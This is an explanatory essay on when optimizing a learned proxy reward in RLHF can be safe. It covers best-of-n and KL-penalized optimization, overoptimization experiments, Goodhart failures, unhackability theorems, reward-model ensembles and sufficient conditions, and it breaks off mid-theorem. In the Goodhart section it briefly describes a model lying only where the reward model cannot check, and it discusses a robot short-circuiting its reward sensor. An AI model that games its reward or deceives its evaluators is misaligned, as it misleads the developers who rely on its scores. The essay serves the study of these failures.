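# When optimizing a proxy reward alone can be safe: the assumptions that would be enough

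## Proxy rewards, true rewards and the ways of optimizing them

Developers train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. They often do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm changes the model so that its outputs earn higher scores. Nobody has a formula for the quality developers care about, and paying people to grade every output would cost too much, so a second model, trained on a limited set of human judgments, supplies the scores. Its score is called a proxy reward, and a common worry is that outputs can come to score well without being good.

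For an output y, the true reward V(y) is what the developers want to maximize, and the proxy reward U(y) is the score that the algorithm maximizes. The reward error is the difference, X(y) = U(y) − V(y), so an answer that deserves a 2 and scores a 5 has an error of 3. (All three also depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out.) During training, the developers observe only U, so they cannot tell whether it is rising because V is rising or only because X is. Any claim that optimizing U is safe therefore rests on an assumption about how U and V relate. To find out V for a particular output, the developers need ground truth, meaning a direct measurement such as a trusted human label.

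In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The reference policy, π₀, is the language model before optimization.

### How developers fit a reward model

The usual proxy for a language model is a reward model: a neural network, often itself a language model, with an added component that outputs a single number. It learns from comparisons. The reference policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, who may be a person or another AI system, marks the better one. The standard statistical model for such data, named after Bradley and Terry, takes the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ to be

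1 / (1 + exp(−(U(y) − U(y′)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the zero point of U is arbitrary. A constant error is also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if U = V + c for every output, the proxy ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does. Only the variation in X between outputs matters.

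It also matters which outputs the reward model was trained on. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) measures a reward model's quality by the average of X² over outputs drawn from the reference policy π₀. Training on such outputs keeps roughly this average small, but the error on rare outputs can still be very large. For example, an error of 100 on an output that π₀ produces once in a million times adds only 0.01 to the average.

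### Two ways of optimizing the proxy

Every method of raising U moves probability away from what π₀ would have written. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from the new policy π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference is a fair coin and the new policy is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

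The simpler method is best-of-n. Draw n outputs from the reference policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest U. The model's weights stay as they were. Since an output can win only if it was among the n draws, its probability grows at most n-fold, and the KL divergence from the reference is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 256 comes to about 4.5 nats. Many papers had used this expression as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. Their example has two equally likely answers, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n then returns the better answer with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. When every single output is improbable enough that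 the same one hardly ever turns up twice among the n draws, the formula is close to exact.

The other method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm samples outputs, scores them, and changes the model's weights so that the high-scoring ones become more likely, over many rounds. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting, so that the quantity to maximize is

E_π[U(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

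where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form:

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this policy π* and substitute it into the objective, which rearranges to β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*. The formula assumes that Z is finite, and it describes the ideal end point, which a real training run only approximates. Take two answers that the reference writes equally often and whose scores differ by one point. With β = 1 the optimum prefers the higher-scoring one by odds of 2.7 to 1, and with β = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1. Lowering β therefore plays the part that raising n plays in best-of-n.

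### Chi-squared divergence and the tails of the error

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y)/π₀(y) over outputs drawn from π. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so large ratios increase it much more. Suppose the new policy gives an answer 1% of the time that the reference policy gave once in a million times, and the relative proportions of all other answers stay the same. The ratio for that answer is 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

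For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence quickly outgrows the KL divergence as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of divergences, and its order-2 bound implies a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). This is roughly n/2, so at n = 256 it is about 127, while the KL bound is 4.5. Chi-squared divergence can also be used to measure coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy already assigns to the outputs that a better policy would produce. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient of a better policy as its chi-squared divergence from the reference plus one, so a low coefficient means good coverage.

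The error in a proxy reward is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential. For example, an error that exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ is light-tailed. It exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million. An error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² (for t above 1) is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and 20 once in 400. The largest of 10,000 draws is typically around 9 for the light-tailed error and around 100 for the heavy-tailed one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the protection a KL penalty gives can depend on this difference.

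### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

Plotting true reward against the amount of optimization takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and used its score in place of V. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

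The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. This is overoptimization, in which further gains in the proxy come with losses in the true reward.

Two simple curves fitted the gold score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set that policy's own gold score to zero. Then

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d·(a − b·d);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d·(a − b·log d).

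The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the rate at which it erodes. (The original letters are α and β, changed here to avoid confusion with the penalty strength.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the reference policy's level at d = a/b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), though the researchers doubt this form very near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

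Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable change in score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

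The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 against a proxy of 12 million parameters returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, which shows that the gold model can also misjudge answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

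Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in several other settings, but not in every run. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found it where a language model grades answers against a written list of criteria. A stronger judge's score peaked near training step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same inverted U in methods that train no separate reward model. In contrast, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the gold score leveled off under a KL penalty without collapsing, although by the end of training 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in gold reward.

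### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). This idea became known as Goodhart's law. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, a division that Gao and colleagues applied to reward models.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then outputs with a proxy reward of 4 have an average true reward of 2, because on average half of their proxy reward is noise. Let the conditional mean m(u) be the average true reward of reference outputs whose proxy reward is u. Here m(u) = u/2. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better output on average, so noise of this kind cannot make the gold curve turn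 down.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy was valid. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to account for most of the fall in their gold scores.

In the *causal* kind, the proxy measures something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

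*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that exploits the proxy to pursue its own goals. A model with some other goal might lie only in claims it could tell the reward model was unable to check. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

### What "safe" can mean

People who call optimizing a proxy safe may mean any of three guarantees. The weakest is that the optimized policy is *never worse than the reference*, so its average true reward is at least that of π₀. Leaving the model unchanged satisfies this, so the guarantee is useful only with a reason to expect a gain. A stronger guarantee is that the policy is *improving at every step*, so that a larger n or a smaller β never lowers the average true reward. Huang and colleagues use "scaling-monotonic" for a similar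 guarantee, that an algorithm's performance does not degrade as the number of samples grows, though it may stop improving. The third is that the result is *close to the best achievable*. Regret measures this as the average true reward of some good comparison policy minus that of the optimized policy.

The best-of-n curve shows how much these can differ. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen for convenience, the gold score rises to a peak of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and does not drop below the reference until 25 nats. Between 6.25 and 25 nats, the policy is getting worse but is still better than the reference. If a policy optimized on the gold score itself could have reached 3, stopping exactly at the peak would still leave a regret of 1.75.

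All three guarantees concern averages over outputs, so a policy can satisfy any of them and still, in rare cases, give an answer far worse than anything the reference policy is likely to write.

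## The view that a proxy alone can never show a true gain

Developers who optimize a proxy know the proxy reward of every output they sample. They can also compute how likely the reference and optimized policies are to produce it, and they may have ground truth for a limited set of labelled outputs. Suppose that two true rewards both fit this information, and that the optimized policy is better than the reference under one and worse under the other. Any analysis of this information must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Neither more proxy scores nor a better analysis of them can help. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the change in true reward.

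### Two worlds with the same proxy scores

Suppose the reference policy writes three types of answer.

| Type | Probability | U | V in world A | V in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 2 | −5 | 2 |

The rare answers might be detailed, confident and false (world A) or exceptionally good (world B). The proxy has no error in world B, but in world A it has an error of 7 on the rare answers and none on the others.

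Best-of-n returns a rare answer if any of the n draws is rare, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It returns an ordinary answer only if all n draws are ordinary, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. In all other cases it returns a good answer.

| n | Proxy reward (both worlds) | True reward in A | True reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.43 | 1.10 |
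| 1,000 | 1.63 | −2.79 | 1.63 |

In world A the true reward peaks at n = 27 and is below the reference policy's level from n = 164 onwards. In world B it never falls. Someone who sees only the proxy column cannot tell which world they are in.

Labels from the reference policy may not help either. A random sample of 500 reference answers has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no rare answer. In that case, the labels are identical in both worlds, and the proxy is exactly right on every labelled answer. The developers would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rare answer. A high correlation between U and V is not a safeguard. In world A, the correlation over the whole reference distribution is still about 0.77, because each type counts in proportion to how often the reference policy writes it. The optimized policy writes the rare type far more often.

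The same construction works for any proxy. Take a true reward V that fits the data, and a set T of unlabelled outputs to which the optimized policy π gives more probability than the reference π₀ does. Lower V by an amount c on T and leave it alone elsewhere. The new true reward still fits every score and every label, but the gain in true reward from π₀ to π shrinks by

c·(π(T) − π₀(T)),

so a large enough c turns any gain into a loss. How large c must be depends on how far the policy has moved. At n = 1,000 in the example, best-of-n is worse than the reference as soon as the rare type's true reward is below about −0.43. At n = 30 it would have to be below about −29. Some true reward always reverses the verdict, but after light optimization it may have to be a very strange one. People who want to call the proxy safe must give a reason for excluding it, and that reason is their assumption.

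### A no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a general version of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent observes a reward that may differ from the true one by an amount that can depend on the state. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure regret as a total over time, relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards.

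The proof pairs any world with a mirror world, in which each state's true reward V is replaced with 1 − V and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards over t steps in one world and t steps in the other add up to t. Let M and m be the largest and smallest true totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The best total in the mirror world is then t − m. An agent that earns G in the original world has a regret of M − G there and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These regrets sum to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Applied to the world where M − m is largest, this shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it still cannot tell from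 its observations whether the cake reward is the corrupt one.

The theorem did not surprise Everitt and colleagues, because it allows every possible corruption, which leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They took it as a reason to state the connection precisely. Their main assumption is that the designers know certain states to be free of corruption and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They considered a uniform limit on the error instead, but all their own examples violated it. To simplify the problem further, they assumed that the agent can reach every state, can stay in any state, and has plenty of high-reward states to choose from.

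Even this was not enough for an agent that learns only from observed rewards. Suppose the agent explores and then settles on the state it ranks highest. In another world with the same observed rewards, that state could have the minimum true reward, while the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states. The agent's average regret per step can therefore approach 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of risky states, or 0.99 if N is 100. The result applies both to an agent that maximizes observed reward and to a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

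A different source of evidence, called "decoupled" feedback, did work. It lets the agent learn about a state's reward while in some other state, for example from a supervisor or from stories that people tell. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt, and that every state's reward can be observed either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. A majority vote among more than 2q states is then always right, and the agent's average regret falls to zero over time. Choosing at random among high-scoring states can also limit the damage if such states greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

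The majority vote relies on the assumption that corruption depends on where the agent observes from. That is plausible for a broken sensor, but when a reward model misjudges a piece of text, the error usually comes from the text itself, so asking again from elsewhere may give the same wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that misjudgements by evaluators probably require different assumptions.

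### When a proxy can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what a proxy must be like for optimizing it never to go wrong. They call two rewards, U and V, *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise average U while lowering average V. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*. A reward is *trivial* on the set if every policy in it earns the same average reward, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically.

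The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that from some policy in the set, every sufficiently small change in the probabilities gives another policy in the set. On such a set, any two non-trivial rewards U and V that are unhackable must be equivalent. This is because average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. For a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers, the average of U is the sum of π(y)·U(y), and the average of V is the sum of π(y)·V(y). Unless V is U multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, some small shift of probability raises one average and lowers the other.

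This rules out even some proxies that rank every output correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that gives the worst answer 60% of the time and the best 40% of the time has an average proxy reward of 0.8 and an average true reward of 4. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the average proxy reward but cuts the average true reward by three quarters.

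The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. The same is true of the set of all policies within a small KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every answer some probability.

A proxy can be unhackable over a finite set of policies even if it leaves out part of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each, ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms because no choice with a higher proxy reward has a lower true reward. This stops being true once the robot can randomize, as language models do. If it switches from cleaning the attic and the kitchen to cleaning the attic and the bedroom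 55% of the time, and otherwise nothing, its expected proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.1 while its expected true reward falls from 2 to 1.1.

The original paper claimed that every finite set with at least two genuinely different policies allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that plan inside a learned simulation, added a missing condition. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial proxy either prefers the same policy as the true reward, which makes it equivalent, or prefers the other, which makes it hackable. The correction is small, and the theorem about open sets still holds, as the 2026 paper proves again by a different method.

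The result for finite sets guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular proxy is suitable. In world A above, the best-of-n policies for n from 1 to 27 form a finite set on which U and V agree perfectly. But the developers would have to know V to know that they should stop at 27.

Despite these results, a hackable proxy can be safe to optimize in practice. Hackability requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and an optimizer may never move from one to the other. With the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 above, best-of-n always picks the answer that the true reward would pick, so it is safe for every n even though the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out a guarantee that any increase in the proxy, however it came about, is a true gain,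 but it leaves room for guarantees that also rest on assumptions about a particular optimization method.

### If the worst case is improbable

One reply is that world A is contrived. The mirror worlds of the no-free-lunch theorem are even stranger, since everything that looks good in them is bad. On this view, developers have no reason to worry about a true reward that nobody would think likely.

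The reply is reasonable, and in the example, acting on it can depend on the probability p that the developers give to world A. Going from n = 1 to n = 1,000 gains about 1.53 in world B and loses about 2.89 in world A, so it is worthwhile on average if p is below roughly 35%. At n = 30, the policy is better than the reference in both worlds, whatever p is. A developer with a well-founded p therefore has a rational basis for choosing n, and it is a weak objection that the choice would turn out badly in some conceivable world.

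But the developers have to estimate p from other evidence, most plausibly from other proxies whose results people have checked. Their own proxy scores are equally probable in both worlds, and so are 500 labels that happen to include no rare answer, so neither can supply p. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Whether that frequency is informative about a reward model trained on human comparisons is a matter of judgement. Developers who used it would be relying on ground truth about other systems and assuming that their own system is similar.

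Even with this reply, the original point holds, because a prior over true rewards is itself an assumption about how U and V relate. The claim of safety is only as good as that prior. We can at least state and criticize a prior, which is better than treating the rising score as evidence in itself.

### Ensembles as a substitute for ground truth

A second reply is that training several reward models and comparing them can reveal errors without any ground truth. If the models disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong, and the optimizer can avoid that output or discount its score.

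In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on two summarization tasks and a dialogue task. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning runs per seed. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on one summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the reward models diverged on optimized outputs. In the dialogue task and that same summarization task, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Disagreement between reward models therefore provides information that accuracy on ordinary data does not. Ensembles of five were also more robust than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs.

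Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They scored each answer either by the lowest score in the ensemble or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule they saw no overoptimization in best-of-n, up to n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. However, a gold reward model supplied the preference labels in these experiments, so a bias common to human annotators could not enter the labels. The evidence that the ensembles had worked also came from the gold model's scores, and the ensembles' own scores could not have provided it.

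An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved this in a few lines in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The score of member j is Uⱼ = V + Xⱼ, where V is the true reward and Xⱼ is the member's error. Let h be any function of the output whose average is zero. Adding h to V and subtracting it from every Xⱼ changes the true reward but leaves every score, and so every disagreement between members, the same. This is the two-world argument again, since world A is world B with h equal to −7 on the rare answers, apart from a constant that makes no difference.

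Their formulas also separate the error that ensemble members share from the error that is independent for each member. Averaging J members divides the variance of the independent part by J and leaves the shared part unchanged. Because disagreement among members measures only the independent part, their average can be badly wrong when they agree closely and accurate when they disagree a good deal.

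How much error do real judges share? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the errors of nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation, and for this panel it gives 2.18. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never bring the number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, 3.51 independent judges out of ten, but changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

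These panels judged fixed sets of items. Optimization makes the problem worse because it favours outputs that raise the combined score, and averaging leaves mostly shared errors to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarizers tuned for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, summarizers tuned for quality became wordy, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The ensembles did not prevent any of this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators at first solved more school mathematics problems. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

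Suppose, in the three-type example, that the members of an ensemble learned from 500 labels that included no rare answers, so their scores for the rare type are extrapolations. If the extrapolations differ widely, a cautious rule avoids the rare type, and best-of-1,000 has a true reward of about 1 in both worlds. That prevents a loss in world A but gives up a gain of 0.63 in world B. If all the members extrapolate to about 2, the ensemble behaves like the single proxy. Disagreement is a useful warning that the proxy is extrapolating, but agreement supports a claim of safety only if the members' errors are mostly independent, which is a further assumption.

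A stronger judge held back from training does not remove the difficulty, because it also makes errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key to show which judge is closer to the truth.

### Labels from before and after optimization

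The argument applies only to proxy scores combined with labels on outputs that the optimized policy does not favour. Labels on the optimized policy's own outputs directly measure what the developers want to know.

In the example, at n = 1,000, about 63% of the selected answers are rare, so five labels on selected answers miss the rare type only 0.7% of the time, while 500 labels on reference answers miss it 61% of the time. In this setting, k labels on best-of-n answers are as likely to reveal the rare type as k·n labels on reference answers, because each selected answer has already outscored n − 1 others. With best-of-n, developers can easily get these labels in advance by drawing a few thousand reference answers, scoring them automatically and sending only the top ones to people. Reinforcement learning is harder to check ahead of time because it can favour outputs that the reference policy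 would almost never write.

Labels gathered on the reference policy before training still measure how accurate the proxy is on typical outputs and give an upper bound on how often it fails on them. What they imply about the optimized policy depends on coverage, from which Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on regret.

Labels gathered afterwards support only a narrow conclusion. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, corrects a proxy with feedback and proves that the corrected proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the reference and the one that is optimal for the corrected proxy. This is enough to claim that the optimized policy is no worse than the reference, but it implies nothing about any other policy. If the developers keep optimizing, or retrain the proxy on the new labels and start again, they get a policy that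 nobody has checked.

Checking can also require a lot of data when the aim is a formal guarantee instead of a rough average. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on an ensemble's error from 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. The certificate was valid but too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that developers should use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it.

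## What any sufficient assumption has to guarantee

We can work out exactly what an assumption about U and V must imply to guarantee a gain in true reward for two ways of optimizing the proxy, the KL-penalized optimum and best-of-n.

### The covariance condition for the KL-penalized optimum

Write λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and more optimization. The optimal policy is then

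π_λ(y) = π₀(y)·exp(λ·U(y)) / Z(λ),

and λ = 0 gives back the reference policy. Now increase λ slightly. The logarithm of π_λ(y) is log π₀(y) + λ·U(y) − log Z(λ), and the derivative of log Z(λ) is the current average proxy reward, E_λ[U]. The log-probability of an output therefore changes at the rate U(y) − E_λ[U]. Outputs that score above the current average gain probability, and the others lose it. Multiplying this rate by V(y)·π_λ(y) and adding up over all outputs gives the change in average true reward:

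d/dλ E_λ[V] = E_λ[V·(U − E_λ[U])] = Cov_λ(U, V).

The true reward V rises with λ exactly when its covariance with the proxy reward U is positive under the current policy, meaning that outputs with above-average proxy rewards also tend to have above-average true rewards. Replacing V with U in the same formula gives the variance of U, which is never negative, so the proxy reward cannot fall as λ increases, even if the true reward does.

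Since U = V + X, Cov_λ(U, V) equals Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(X, V). Errors therefore make the true reward fall only if they tend to be larger on worse outputs, strongly enough that their negative covariance with V outweighs the variance of V.

In world A of the three-type example, where the rare, top-scoring answers have a true reward of −5, the condition soon fails.

| λ | Share of rare answers | Proxy reward | True reward | Covariance of U and V |
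|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1.92 | 2.9% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 1.22 | −1.02 | −1.38 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.27, near λ = 1.92, and drops below the reference policy's level at about λ = 2.81. A positive covariance under the reference policy guarantees only that some small first step increases the true reward, not how small that step must be. The early trend is no better a guide, because the covariance is larger at λ = 1 than at the start.

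The derivative matters for the guarantee that the policy improves at every step. For the weaker guarantee, that it is never worse than the reference, the relevant quantity is the total change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains a proof that for any quantity, and so for V,

E_λ[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(V, exp(λU)) / Z(λ).

Ordinary reference data may not be enough to check this covariance, even though it is taken under the reference policy. V is now paired with exp(λU), which at λ = 3 is 1 for an ordinary answer, 20 for a good one and 403 for a rare one, so an estimate from a sample depends heavily on the few highest-scoring outputs in it. Aouad and colleagues used this kind of reweighting to approximate the KL-penalized optimum from 8,192 reference answers per prompt. As with best-of-n, they found that the gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons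 used to train the proxy. However, an answer too rare to appear in the pool gets no weight at any λ.

The guarantee of being close to the best achievable is more demanding. Let π_V be the policy that would be optimal, with the same penalty, if developers could optimize V itself. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives any other policy π's shortfall from π_V in penalized true reward as β·KL(π‖π_V). The log-ratio between the proxy's optimum and π_V is λ·X plus a constant, so the proxy's optimum has zero shortfall only if X is the same for every output. In world A the shortfall is already about 0.19 at λ = 1.92, where the true reward peaks.

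### The conditional-mean condition for best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. List the possible proxy rewards in increasing order as u₁, u₂, …, u_K, and let F_k be the probability that a reference output scores u_k or less. All n draws score u_k or less with probability F_kⁿ, so the selected output scores higher than u_k with probability 1 − F_kⁿ, which grows with n. Among outputs with the same score, best-of-n has no preference, so their average true reward stays at the conditional mean m(u). The average true reward of the selected output is therefore

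m(u₁) + Σ (m(u_{k+1}) − m(u_k))·(1 − F_kⁿ),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K − 1. If m never decreases, no term in the sum is negative and none shrinks as n grows, so more selection never hurts. If m falls between the second-highest score and the highest, more selection eventually does hurt. The last term has the F_k closest to 1, so it is still changing after the others have settled.

In world A, m takes the values 0, 1 and −5, and the formula becomes

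(1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 6·(1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The first part is the gain from replacing ordinary answers with good ones. It reaches 0.96 by n = 30 and cannot exceed 1. The second is the loss from replacing good answers with rare ones, which is only 0.18 at n = 30 but grows towards 6. The 28th draw is the first that adds more to the loss than to the gain.

A conditional mean that never decreases is sufficient but not necessary. If m were 0, −0.01 and 2 with the same probabilities, every extra draw would still help on average, because the increase from −0.01 to 2 outweighs the drop from 0 to −0.01.

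The condition also covers the KL-penalized optimum π_λ. The ratio π_λ(y)/π₀(y) depends on the output only through its score, so m is the same under π_λ as under the reference policy π₀, and Cov_λ(U, V) equals Cov_λ(U, m(U)). If two outputs drawn independently from π_λ have scores U and U′, this covariance is half the average of (U − U′)·(m(U) − m(U′)). When m never decreases, the two factors never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative at any λ.

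When m falls, the damage depends on the optimization method. In world A, the true reward peaks at 0.78 under best-of-n but never exceeds 0.27 under the KL-penalized optimum. About 3% of answers are rare at either peak, but best-of-27 returns a good answer 92% of the time and the KL-penalized optimum only 42%. The KL-penalized optimum responds to the gaps between scores. A rare answer scores one point more than a good one, and a good answer scores one point more than an ordinary one, so raising λ multiplies the odds of rare over good by the same factor as the odds of good over ordinary.

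Both conditions have to hold for each prompt separately, because best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum compare only answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has two answers with proxy rewards of 0 and 1 and true rewards of 1 and 0. Another prompt has two answers with proxy rewards of 10 and 11 and true rewards of 11 and 10. Over all four answers, U and V have a correlation of 0.98, but selecting by proxy reward picks the worse answer on both prompts. So a calibration curve that pools prompts can look excellent even when m falls on every prompt.

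### How often the true reward can turn

The rise and fall in world A is a common pattern, and Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that nothing more complicated can happen. Their theorem concerns a family of distributions over proxy rewards x, with densities p_θ(x), in which a larger θ means stronger optimization. It has two conditions on the family:

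- for any θ₁ < θ₂, the ratio p_θ₂(x)/p_θ₁(x) strictly increases with x, so stronger optimization always favours higher scores;
- the derivative of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ is continuous in x and strictly increases with x.

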